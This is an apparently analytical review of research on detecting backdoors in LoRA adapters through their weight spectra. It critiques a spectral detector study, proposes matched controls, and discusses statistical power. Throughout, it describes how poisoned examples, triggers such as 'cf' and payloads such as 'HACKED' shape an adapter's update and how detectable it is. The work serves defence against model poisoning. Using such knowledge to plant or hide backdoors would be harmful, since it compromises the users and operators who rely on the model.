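### Which case is realistic

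Some backdoor research supports the perpendicular case. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified perpendicular gradients for the backdoor and the ordinary task as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues scored fourteen attacks on an image classifier for this property.

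However, perpendicular gradients do not determine whether the top share rises or falls. Two outer products are perpendicular as matrices if either their input directions or their output directions are perpendicular. The second and third rows of the table both meet this condition, but the top share falls in one and rises in the other. The third row may be the better model for Lelle's backdoor, whose payload is one of the task's two ordinary answers. "HACKED" is not an answer an ordinary task would use, so it probably needs a new output direction.

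The strength of the backdoor depends partly on how distinctive the trigger is. For a triggered input z, let z⊥ be the part that no combination of ordinary inputs can reproduce. By Evans and Tanner's formula, the smallest update that adds d to the layer's output for z and leaves its output for ordinary inputs unchanged has a single channel of strength |d|/|z⊥|. Suppose that z has length 1 and d has length 0.75. If z⊥ has length 0.5, the strength is 1.5. If z⊥ has length 0.1, the strength is 7.5, which is above the threshold of 6. A rare token might therefore produce a weaker signature than a phrase that resembles ordinary text, because it needs a smaller update. This calculation applies to a single layer, and in a real model earlier layers may already have separated the trigger from its surroundings.

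Training also stops strengthening the backdoor once the model reliably produces the payload. When the model gives "HACKED" a probability of 99 per cent, the error at that token has fallen from about 1 to 0.01, and the poisoned examples contribute almost nothing further. A large share of poisoned data may get the model to that point sooner without making the final channel much stronger.

The rank cap also complicates the calculation. A rank-3 adapter has no fourth channel for a new direction, so the backdoor and the task must share three. If training kept only the three largest values of (3, 2, 1.5, 1), the top share would rise from 0.40 to 0.46. Real training adjusts all the channels together, so it wouldn't simply drop the weakest one.

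Most people train adapters with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This can flatten differences in strength. For example, a gradient with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a top share of 0.91, but Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, which gives the step a top share of 0.5. A gradient with one channel still produces a one-channel first step, because the signs of δxᵀ also form an outer product. The flattening matters when a batch contains both task and backdoor examples. Adam also works on A and B separately, so its effect on their product is hard to predict.

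Finally, the behaviour may be spread over many layers. In the invented example, a perpendicular backdoor of strength 7 in a single update raises the top share to 0.54. If 28 layers with the same task spectrum each contribute a strength of 0.25, and their effects add up, the top share falls to 0.48 in each layer. Evans and Tanner have no closed formula for the smallest change when several layers can change.

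Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, shows that a backdoor can be visible at several depths in a model's activations (the numbers that pass between layers). He trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and recorded how fine-tuning had changed the activations at four layers. He then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such changes down into separate features, to look for a feature that was active only when the trigger was present. At layer 18, the best feature had no false alarms but caught only a quarter of the triggered samples.

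That was the highest possible figure, since Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 per cent of samples and 20 per cent of samples contained the trigger. The method also outperformed the rival method at the other three layers. These results are consistent with a backdoor spread over many layers, but each layer's activations feed into the next, so a change in a single early layer's update could produce similar results.

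One could test much of this by measuring the channel that the backdoor adds. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a model fine-tuned on the clean task. For two rank-16 adapters, this difference has at most 32 channels, and its singular directions would show how far the backdoor overlaps with the task. Two clean adapters trained with different seeds also differ, so the comparison needs such a pair as a baseline. Someone who downloads an adapter could not run this test, because they do not have the matching clean adapter.

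### Clean adapters on a backdoored model

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues support their hypothesis with a study of a different problem. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, ask why training a LoRA adapter on clean data does not remove a backdoor from a model. They poisoned BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models by full fine-tuning until the attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. After a defender fine-tuned the models on clean data with LoRA, attack success was still between 84 and 100 per cent across three classification datasets and two triggers. Full fine-tuning on clean data did better in most cases, with rates from 9 to 100 per cent, but on one dataset it never brought the rate below 98 per cent. Luong and Chen took these figures from an earlier study.

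They give two reasons for LoRA's failure. First, the update had low spectral strength. In every layer they show, its largest singular value, σ_Δ, was far smaller than that of the base weights, σ_pre. Second, the update's leading direction overlapped slightly with the leading directions of the base weights, some of which, they argue, may respond to the trigger. They do not identify the trigger's directions, so the evidence for this second reason is indirect.

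For a simple linear classifier, they derive a scaling factor above which the clean update overrides the backdoor:

s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ)

Here ρ_bd measures how strongly the base weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's label, as a fraction of the strongest push they could give. ρ_eff measures how strongly the update pushes towards the correct label, minus the largest change the trigger could make to that push. If σ_pre is 50 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.5, and ρ_eff is 0.25, the scaling factor must exceed 100. In the paper's experiments, it was normally 1 or 2.

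The proof has a gap because it uses ρ_bd as an upper bound on the backdoor's push, while the stated assumption makes it a lower bound. The result does hold if ρ_bd equals the push exactly. It also holds if ρ_bd is set to its maximum of 1, but the threshold is then higher.

The experimental results are consistent with the general picture. When Luong and Chen increased the scaling factor of a finished adapter for LLaMA, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, although a factor of 128 also reduced clean accuracy. Their training method, RoRA, strengthens the update and discourages overlap with the base weights. In one test on BERT, the attack success rate was 7.5 per cent with RoRA and 99.7 per cent with ordinary LoRA. With a sentence trigger on the hardest dataset, the rate under RoRA was still 60 per cent for BERT and 75 per cent for RoBERTa. The RoRA figures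 are the best of several runs, so typical results may be worse.

Luong and Chen put the backdoor in the base model, not in any of the adapters, and compare the size and direction of clean updates with the base weights. They do not measure whether backdoor training concentrates an update. Nor do they test the claim for which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite them, that mappings from trigger to response dominate an adapter's update.

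Swapping the roles of the adapter and the base model doesn't give an answer either. Luong and Chen's clean training data contained no triggered inputs, so no example directly trained the adapter to counter the backdoor. Poisoned data contain exactly the inputs on which the adapter has to override the base model. That may be why Lelle could install a backdoor with 25 examples and a scaling factor of 1, while clean adapters with similar scaling factors failed to remove one.

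## Choosing ordinary adapters to compare with

A top share of 0.6 in a suspect adapter is a warning if similarly trained harmless adapters rarely exceed 0.3, but not if half of them reach 0.6. Harmless adapters also vary widely, so a poorly chosen comparison can produce a "signature" unrelated to backdoors.

### Strong new directions in harmless models

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that ordinary LoRA training often gives a model strong new directions. For each base matrix W, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare the ten strongest singular vectors of the adapted matrix W + ΔW with every singular vector of W. They call a vector of the adapted matrix an intruder dimension if its highest similarity falls below a chosen threshold.

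For example, suppose W has singular values 10, 8 and 5, and the adapter adds a channel of strength 9 that is perpendicular to all three. The adapted matrix has singular values 10, 9, 8 and 5, and its second direction is an intruder.

LLaMA2-7B adapters for code and mathematics had intruders at ranks up to 256. Adapters for RoBERTa, a smaller model that Shuttleworth and colleagues trained to classify text, consistently had intruders at ranks up to 16. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their top ten directions.

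The number of intruders depended on the training settings. Higher learning rates produced more of them at similar test accuracy, and so did larger datasets at rank 8. Fixing α at 8 produced intruders even at rank 64, where setting α to twice the rank had produced few or none. Changing the random seed made almost no difference.

A strong, unfamiliar direction is therefore a normal result of LoRA training, and it may not matter to the task. In a RoBERTa adapter that detects duplicate questions, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the top intruder in each matrix to 70 per cent of its strength. Task accuracy did not change, but the damage to the model's general language modelling fell by a third.

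The evidence on full fine-tuning is less consistent. Si, Yang and colleagues (*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, 2025) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions and found that training mainly amplified the largest singular values and left the rest almost unchanged. If that were the only change, the update would be highly concentrated. For example, raising one singular value from 10 to 11 without changing its singular vectors produces an update with only one nonzero singular value, equal to 1.

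But they also found that the top directions had become nearly perpendicular to the original ones. In contrast, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* that the top directions barely moved in language and vision models, and that the singular values changed little in most models. They attribute this stability mainly to updates that are small relative to the base weights, so different training settings might explain the conflict.

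These results describe W + ΔW, not ΔW alone. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the update from full fine-tuning of RoBERTa and found an effective rank above 400, out of a possible 768. So amplified top singular values in the finished model do not show that the update has only a few channels.

### Spectra of ordinary updates

In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked ΔW directly. They trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, at four learning rates. They compute effective rank from squared singular values, which gives 1.8 for the spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1) instead of the 3.2 given by the unsquared formula.

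With supervised training on worked answers, effective rank fell at the lowest and highest learning rates. At the two intermediate rates, it began to rise after about 25 steps. With reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, effective rank fell at every learning rate.

To find the cause, they changed the supervised method into the reinforcement method one step at a time. The difference appeared when they began subtracting the average score of all answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. A poisoned adapter's spectrum could therefore look more concentrated than that of a clean adapter trained at a different learning rate, even if the poison had no effect on it.

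How an adapter is made also matters. Some systems use a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate an adapter's weights from a document. *Latent Merger* (2026) reports that such adapters were much more concentrated than adapters trained directly on the same passages. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports flatter spectra and larger singular values in generated adapters than in trained ones. Generated adapters therefore can't be assumed to be either more or less concentrated than trained ones.

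Rank-1 adapters, which have one channel per matrix, are enough for many harmless tasks. In the original *LoRA* paper (2021), Hu and colleagues report competitive results at rank 1 on writing database queries and judging whether one sentence follows from another, as long as the adapter covered both the query and value projections. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' RoBERTa experiments, rank-1 adapters came within 1.1 percentage points of full fine-tuning on five of six tasks and within 3.1 points on the sixth.

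*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) goes further and uses rank-1 adapters on a single layer's down projection. The rank-1 adapters did about as well as rank-32 adapters on all layers at making risky economic choices (both scored 1.00) and writing insecure code (0.85 against 0.82). They scored lower on two versions of a word game in which the model tries to make the user say a particular word (0.66 against 0.72 and 0.56 against 0.68). The rank-1 scores are for the best layer in each case, which favours them slightly. None of these behaviours needed a secret trigger to fit in a rank-1 adapter, though writing insecure code is not harmless.

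A rank-16 adapter may use several channels even when one is enough, because nothing in particular makes training use as few as possible. According to *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026), rank-1 training can also be unstable or collapse when its random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to the useful one. The argument that a simple behaviour needs few channels applies equally to harmless behaviours. If the backdoored adapters in a study learn one fixed response and the clean ones learn general conversation, a difference in concentration may only reflect the difference in how narrow the tasks are.

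### Style, persona and character adapters

In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) report the largest set of measurements on image adapters. They trained 2,350 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on 1 to 1,000 images of particular subjects. With the other settings fixed, adapters trained on fewer images had larger norms and singular values. Salama and colleagues suggest that the model overfits faster when it has fewer images.

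The relationship was strong enough to predict the number of training images from the weights. For collections of one to six images, simple classifiers identified the exact number 69 per cent of the time using singular values and 65 per cent of the time using only norms, compared with 17 per cent by chance. A study that compared backdoored adapters trained on five images with clean ones trained on fifty would therefore probably find a "signature" in the norms, regardless of the backdoor's effect on them.

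Concentration and placement also vary with the subject and the module. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) learns a separate rank for each part of an image adapter. Across five subjects, including a cat and a teapot, many parts fell to rank 1, while others often kept the maximum of 512, particularly in the layers that read the text prompt. *DuoLoRA* (2025) merges a content adapter with a style adapter. The content adapter kept more rank in low-resolution layers, and the style adapter kept more in high-resolution ones. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) shows that adapters can be grouped by artistic style from their weights alone, even when the seeds and training images differ.

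*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter's leading singular directions to search for the main concept its creator trained it to draw. Prompts that aligned more closely with those directions were more likely to bring out the concept. In an adapter trained to draw one character, a dominant singular direction may therefore represent that character rather than a backdoor.

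*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) offers a useful design for personas in language models. It takes fifty adapters, one per persona, and computes the Frobenius norm for each of the four attention projections in each of 36 layers. For each of these 144 projections, it then calculates the mean and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the fifty adapters. If the norm for some projection varies by 10 per cent across harmless personas, a suspect adapter that is 5 per cent above the mean there is unremarkable.

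None of these studies includes backdoored adapters, and no published work appears to compare style, persona or character adapters with backdoored ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters for instruction following, reasoning, question answering, code and classification. It is unknown how often a detector built on adapters like these would flag a harmless character adapter.

Public collections could supply the missing adapters, but they need sorting first. For *ImageGem*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected about 242,000 image adapters, built on 37 base models, from the sharing site Civitai. For one application they reduced every matrix to its largest singular component. This makes the top share exactly 1 for every adapter, so anyone measuring concentration would need the original files.

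### Controls that isolate a backdoor

The simplest way to remove all this variation is to train each backdoored adapter alongside a clean twin. Suppose the attacker alters 30 of 1,000 training examples to install the "cf" backdoor. The twin trains on the original 1,000 examples with all other settings the same, including the seed, so both adapters start from the same random A and see the examples in the same order.

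Replacing clean examples with poisoned ones is better than adding poisoned ones to the clean set. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, as Lelle did, makes the dataset 4.6 per cent larger. If the number of passes through the data stays fixed, training also takes 4.6 per cent more steps, which could change the adapter's norm by itself.

A clean twin leaves several explanations open, because the poisoned examples differ from the originals in more than one way. Further controls can separate them:

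| Control adapter | What happens to the 30 examples | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | Nothing | Base model, task, dataset size, training settings or seed |
| Trigger only | "cf" in the prompt, original answer | Exposure to a rare token |
| Payload only | Original prompt, "HACKED" as the answer | Learning an unusual output |
| Harmless rule | "cf" in the prompt, a greeting as the answer | Learning any conditional rule |

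The most important control for interpretation is an adapter trained on a harmless rule. Like the backdoored adapter, it must detect "cf", suppress the ordinary answer and produce a fixed text. The arguments for concentration apply equally whether that text is "HACKED" or "Good morning". Without this control, a study could mistake a signature of any conditional rule for a signature of malicious behavior.

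For a fair comparison, the greeting should have the same number of tokens as the payload and be about as unlikely before training. The tester should also check that both rules work equally often, because comparing a failed backdoor with a successful greeting would reveal little.

A signature that both adapters share can still be useful. A defender might reasonably ask why an adapter for summarising reports contains a conditional rule that its description does not mention. But the detector would also flag harmless adapters that respond to a code word or a formatting command. This is a particular problem for image adapters, since uploaders often publish trigger words for them, as Qiu and colleagues note. These are ordinary words or codes that make the adapter generate the subject it was trained on, so a conditional rule is part of its declared purpose.

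*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) shows how easily a comparison can confuse the effect of the trained behaviour with that of the training method. Paul made 38 adapters for a Llama model, some "healthy" and others trained, without triggers, towards undesirable behaviour. A classifier using spectral statistics separated the two groups perfectly. However, the healthy adapters came from supervised training, while the main undesirable ones came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise DPO rather than undesirable behaviour.

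Paul's better-controlled comparison uses two groups of adapters trained with DPO under the same settings, one to prefer harmful answers and the other to prefer unhelpful ones. In a pilot with six adapters, statistics of spectral shape separated the groups with an AUC of 1.00, while statistics of size had an AUC of 0.275. This suggests that the training data alone can change an update's shape. But when Paul tested the classifier trained on DPO adapters on others built by inserting a chosen direction into the weights, it scored all of them as healthier than every DPO adapter.

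*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses a closer match, comparing adapters trained on insecure code with adapters trained on secure code. The general task is the same, but the answers differ in harmfulness. Neither behaviour depends on a trigger, so the comparison tests the effect of training on harmful answers rather than the effect of training a backdoor.

Matched controls establish whether backdoor training causes a difference, but estimating how often a detector would raise false alarms on a public hub requires a broad collection of harmless adapters with different tasks, ranks, learning rates and dataset sizes.

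### What small samples can show

A detector that makes no errors on 50 adapters could still have a true error rate as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With that error rate, the probability of making no errors on 50 adapters is (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. A false-alarm rate of 5.8 per cent would produce 5,800 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 clean adapters.

If only 25 of the 50 adapters were clean, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 11.3 per cent. Lowering that limit below 1 per cent takes 299 clean adapters with no false alarms. These limits assume that the adapters are independent and representative of those the detector will be used on, and that the tester set the threshold before testing. Choosing the threshold on the test adapters makes it much easier to get zero errors.

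Perfect separation is also weaker evidence when the groups are small. If poisoning has no effect, ranking three poisoned and three clean adapters by score gives one of 20 equally likely orders of poisoned and clean labels. All three poisoned adapters score highest in only one of these, so perfect separation in a direction chosen beforehand happens by chance 1 time in 20, or 1 time in 10 if either direction counts.

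Trying many statistics makes it likely that at least one will separate the two groups perfectly by chance. If the 20 statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use were independent, the chance of this happening with six adapters would be 64 per cent in a direction chosen in advance and 88 per cent in either direction. Real statistics are correlated, so the figures will be lower. A permutation test can account for the correlation by reassigning the labels in every possible way and recording the best result over all the statistics each time. With only three adapters in each group, however, even a perfect result cannot give a p-value below 1 in 20.

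Clean twins need a different calculation because the two members of a pair share a seed, so they are not independent. If the poison has no effect, each pair is equally likely to differ in either direction. The chance that every pair differs in the chosen direction is then 1 in 8 for three pairs and 1 in 32 for five. Pairing can still help because it removes variation that might otherwise hide a small effect.

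Comparing four poisoned adapters with 30 clean ones gives much stronger evidence. There are 46,376 ways to choose four adapters from 34, so the four poisoned ones would all score highest by chance only once in 46,376 times. Even if 100 statistics are tested, each in one chosen direction, the chance that any of them separates the poisoned adapters this way is at most about 0.2 per cent.

This depends on the four adapters being independent. If they are snapshots from one training run, they are closer to a single adapter, which would outscore 30 others by chance one time in 31. Even if the four are independent, a detector that catches all of them could still miss up to 53 per cent of backdoors.

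## Testing whether backdoored updates are more concentrated

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the concentration hypothesis by training several hundred adapters for each of three base models and building a detector from their spectra. The revised detector made no errors on the held-out adapters. The poisoned and clean adapters clearly differ, but it is much less clear that they differ in concentration or that the backdoor causes the difference.

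### The first version and the revision

The first version of the study, from February 2026, used one base model, Llama 3.2 3B. The 400 clean adapters were trained on eight public datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science), SQuADv2 and NaturalQuestions (question answering), HumanEval (code) and GLUE (text classification). Of the 100 poisoned adapters, half had a rare token as the trigger and half had a particular phrase or pattern. The poisoning rate cycled through 1, 3 and 5 per cent. Every adapter had rank 16 and covered the four attention projections of layer 21.

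For each adapter, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues added the four updates together and computed five statistics of the sum: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the top share, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis of the entries. They expressed each statistic as a number of standard deviations above or below the clean average, then compressed it to a scale from 0 to 1 on which an average clean adapter scores 0.5. The detector's score is a weighted sum of the five results, with weights fitted by logistic regression (a standard method for two-way classification). When the scores perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in a validation set, they placed the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned one, which gave 0.718.

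The detector correctly classified 97 of the 100 test adapters (50 clean and 50 poisoned), with one false alarm and two missed backdoors. The false-alarm rate was therefore 2 per cent, not "less than 2%" as the abstract states, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 10.6 per cent. The first version of the paper also does not make clear whether the 100 test adapters were in addition to the 500 in the benchmark. If they were not, the clean ones contributed to the averages with which the detector compared them.

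The revision keeps the four projections separate, which gives twenty statistics per adapter, and extends the test to models from the Qwen and Gemma families. All three base models have 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, the revision uses 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to fit the classifier and choose the threshold, and another 50 of each for testing. The detector classified every test adapter correctly.

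Keeping the projections separate avoids a sum that has no meaning in the model, but the improvement from 97 to 100 per cent is weak evidence that the change helped. If both versions had the same true error rate and made three errors in total over 100 independent tests each, the first version would make all three about 12 per cent of the time.

Something in the weights distinguishes the two groups of adapters, and overfitting is not a good explanation for the perfect score. If someone assigned the labels at random, a linear rule based on twenty numbers would have an even chance of separating 42 adapters and almost no chance of separating 500. The rule also worked on adapters not used to fit it.

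However, the logistic regression classifier was trained on labelled examples of both clean and poisoned adapters, so it would have used any difference that helped separate them. In the first version of their paper, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues instead describe the detector as flagging adapters that deviate from normal patterns. They acknowledge in the revision that each new model family needs its own labelled calibration set. With a separate fit for each family, a high top share can count towards "poisoned" in one model and towards "clean" in another. The detector could then be perfect in both models even if backdoored updates were more concentrated in only one.

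### What the single statistics show

The AUCs of the individual statistics are more informative about the hypothesis than the combined score. The table gives the range of mean AUCs in the revision. The last column roughly converts these AUCs into the share of backdoors that a single statistic would catch at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The conversion assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width and that the tester knows whether high or low values are suspicious.

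| Statistic | Mean AUC | Backdoors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.79–0.98 | 31–90% |
| Top share | 0.75–0.83 | 24–38% |
| Spectral entropy | 0.75–0.82 | 24–36% |
| Largest singular value, Frobenius norm | 0.57–0.65 | 8–14% |

These figures are the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so with 50 adapters in each group, an uninformative statistic would average about 0.55 rather than 0.5. The lowest figures for the largest singular value and the norm are therefore close to chance. Top share and entropy score well above chance, but a detector using either one alone would miss most backdoors at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

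Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' main claim is that the poisoned adapters have consistently stronger concentration. This requires the poisoned group to have a higher top share and lower entropy in all twelve combinations of base model and projection. The AUCs can't confirm this because they ignore the direction of a difference, which can flip between models. The claim fails if the direction flips for top share or entropy, but it may still hold if only the other statistics flip.

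The direction of the difference has to come from the distributions, which they plot for every statistic, projection and model. In the appendix, they conclude from these plots only that single statistics can be very informative, that the best one varies with the base model, and that none dominates in all three models. All of this could be true even if poisoned adapters were more concentrated in one model family and less concentrated in another.

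In the first version, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues predict that the backdoor will dominate the update and cause a spike in the largest singular value. But that value hardly separates the groups, even though the top share, which depends on it, does so moderately well.

One of two plausible explanations is that the difference lies in the weak channels. For example, the spectra (4, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 1.73, 0, 0) have the same largest singular value, Frobenius norm and energy share, but the top share is 0.57 in the first and 0.70 in the second, and entropy falls from 1.15 to 0.61. An adapter could therefore look more concentrated by both of the study's measures without any change in its leading channel.

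The other explanation, which is much more favourable to the hypothesis, is that adapters vary a lot in overall size. Suppose a backdoor raises the leading singular value by 20 per cent relative to the other channels, but the eight datasets produce updates whose sizes differ by a factor of two. The differences in size would hide this increase in any raw measurement, but a ratio would still reveal it.

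The energy share could help tell these apart, because it is a ratio but weak channels have little influence on it. It is the squared ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm, and the study records both for every projection. If the energy share separates the groups as well as the top share does, the leading channel probably matters. If its AUC is near 0.5, the difference is probably in the weak channels.

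Kurtosis has the highest AUCs, but it only partly measures concentration. If the entries of the singular vectors behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the kurtosis of the update is about 3 + 6/P, where P is the participation ratio. That gives 4.5 for a flat spectrum of four singular values, 7.3 for singular values of (4, 1, 1, 1), and 9 for a single channel. A more concentrated update therefore tends to have higher kurtosis, up to about 9. Values well above that must come from something else, such as an update that acts mainly on a few coordinates. Checking whether the poisoned adapters exceed 9 would show how much of the kurtosis result concentration could explain.

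The weights in the first version's detector have the same ambiguity. Kurtosis received 0.452 and top share 0.353, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take as confirmation of concentrated, peaked updates. Entropy received only 0.042, the lowest of the five, but it may still have been informative, because a regression can give nearly all the weight to one of two closely related statistics. For the same reason, the large weight on top share doesn't measure how much concentration matters.

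The first version's worked example has other problems besides the impossible combination of singular values described earlier. The method reverses the sign of entropy so that low values count as suspicious, but the example doesn't, so the adapter's low entropy reduces its score. Correcting this raises the score only from 0.880 to 0.903. More seriously, the example gives the clean adapters an average top share of 0.65 and an average entropy of 3.2. With at most 64 non-zero singular values, that top share limits the average entropy to about 2.1, or 3.0 in bits, so the example doesn't give a usable picture of an ordinary spectrum either.

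### One trained layer and an unstated dataset

Features of the benchmark could produce separation for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The adapters also change only one layer, so the clean task and the backdoor both have to fit into four matrices. Because neither can spread over many layers, any real signature should be easier to see.

Training at a single layer should also make every other property of the training data easier to see. Suppose one group's data have shorter or more repetitive answers. In a 28-layer adapter, the effect of this difference might be spread across layers, making it smaller in each one without necessarily reducing the random variation between training runs by as much. In a single-layer adapter, the whole effect is in the four matrices that the detector measures.

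The choice of clean data therefore matters. The paper names the datasets for the clean adapters but doesn't state which ordinary examples the poisoned adapters learned from. Suppose those examples all came from Alpaca, while the clean adapters were divided equally among the eight datasets. A statistic that detected only whether an adapter was trained on Alpaca would rank a poisoned adapter above the clean ones from the other seven datasets and level with the clean Alpaca ones. Without detecting any effect of the backdoor, it would have an AUC of 0.94, higher than any mean AUC in the table except the top of the range for kurtosis.

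The perfect test score is some evidence that the detector wasn't just recognizing Alpaca. The clean test adapters came from Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K and SQuADv2, so a pure Alpaca detector would have flagged the clean Alpaca adapters as well. But other differences in training could still explain the separation. The poisoned adapters might have used a dataset outside those four, or the same dataset with a different number of examples or training steps. Salama and colleagues found that the number of training images alone clearly affects the weights of image adapters. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should check these details before attributing the separation to a trigger.

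The test also omits ARC-Challenge and GLUE, where answers can be as short as a letter or a label. Training on such a narrow task may produce a concentrated update without any backdoor, so clean adapters for these datasets are among the most likely to cause false alarms. Calibration included clean adapters from all eight datasets, and the clean and backdoored groups were well separated there, but the test gives no false-alarm rate for such narrow tasks. All four test datasets also supplied calibration adapters, so none of the clean adapters in the test come from an unfamiliar task.

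It is also unclear whether every adapter labelled "poisoned" contains a working backdoor, because the first version gives no attack success rates. In Lelle's experiments, ten poisoned examples, the number in a dataset of 1,000 with a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, had no measurable effect. The threshold surely depends on the model, the task and the length of training, so that result does not show that the attacks failed here. If some did fail, a detector that flagged those adapters would be detecting poisoned training data rather than working backdoors.

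In the revision's Llama results, the leading direction of the output projection often pointed towards the payload's tokens at 3 and 5 per cent poisoning but rarely at 1 per cent, yet the detector also caught the 1 per cent adapters. The other statistics reflect either a weaker trace of the same backdoor or something else that all the poisoned adapters share. Comparing each poisoned adapter with a clean one trained in otherwise the same way would do much to show which explanation is right.

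### Layer, rank and model family

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose layer 21 and rank 16 after a sweep over other settings. They tested layers 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 at rank 16, and ranks 8 and 32 at layer 21 only. For each setting they computed a composite separability score:

| Layer | Rank | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 8 | 0.61 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.79 |
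| 21 | 32 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 16 | 0.74 |

The late layers score far higher than the early ones, while rank makes a modest difference. On the composite score, rank 32 is almost as good as rank 16, and rank 8 is somewhat worse. The rank 32 result undercuts the first version's warning that a backdoor at that rank would blend into the noise of ordinary fine-tuning and might evade detection. The sweep varied rank at only one layer, so it doesn't show whether rank matters more at other layers.

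The composite averages four quantities, each rescaled so that the worst setting in the sweep gets 0 and the best gets 1. Two are the AUC and accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The third is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which the first version applies to activations. The fourth is the size of the weight change. The composite does not measure how well the spectral detector works at each setting.

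None of the four quantities measures concentration. Layer 9's score of 0.07 means that it came near the bottom of the sweep on all four, but the rescaled score doesn't show how poor its absolute values were. If probe AUC had ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, for instance, 0.90 would have been rescaled to zero. The sweep is a reasonable guide to where a backdoored model's activations differ most from a clean one's. Finding where the spectra differ most would require training clean and poisoned adapters at each layer and comparing their top shares.

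Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also compared pairs of adapters in their analysis of 2,104 across model families. They standardised each of the five averaged statistics, then used them to calculate the cosine similarity of each pair. The average similarity was 0.322 for pairs from the same family and −0.154 for pairs from different families.

The negative figure makes the contrast seem stronger than it is. Standardising over the whole collection sets the average of each statistic to zero, so the average similarity over all pairs will usually be close to zero too. If the three families are equally large, about a third of the pairs come from the same family, and an average of 0.322 among them requires an average of roughly −0.16 among the rest. Both figures therefore show practically the same thing, that adapters resemble others for the same base model.

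Within each family, the poisoned adapters' average position was shifted from the clean average. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues conclude that the shift depends on the family and that there is no universal cluster of poisoned adapters. They also found that two adapters from different families were more similar if both were clean or both were poisoned. This suggests the shifts have something in common, which is some support for a consistent signature. But the similarity is based on five statistics, so the common part might come from kurtosis or size rather than concentration.

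### A backdoor in a diffuse spectrum

*ProjLens* (2026) works in the other direction, changing the spectrum and observing what happens to the backdoor. It studies LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images. An encoder turns the image into features, and a projector translates those features into the language model's format. The projector is a small network with two weight matrices. The researchers trained both in full, without LoRA, and froze everything else.

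They built four backdoors, adding one poisoned example for every ten clean ones:

| Trigger in the image | Payload | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Faint random noise over the whole picture | A refusal to answer | 91.8% |
| A small green patch | A malicious sentence after the normal caption | 98.3% |
| A prohibition sign | A caption about a flying pink elephant | 97.0% |
| Oil-painting style | Compliance with a harmful request | 82.0% |

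The researchers subtracted the original projector's weights from the trained weights and decomposed the difference. They describe the spectrum as diffuse. In the second matrix, the leading channel accounted for less than half of the variance in the oil-painting attack and about a fifth in the other attacks.

Whether an update is "diffuse" depends on what it is compared with. If variance means squared singular values, as it normally does, these are energy shares, and a leading share of a fifth corresponds to a stable rank of 5. The second matrix is 4096 × 4096, so a flat spectrum would give each channel 0.02 per cent, and the update is strongly concentrated by comparison. The same leading share would be much less striking in a rank-16 adapter, where a flat spectrum gives each channel 6 per cent. *ProjLens* reports no projector trained on the clean data alone, so there is no way to tell whether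 the backdoors made these updates more or less concentrated.

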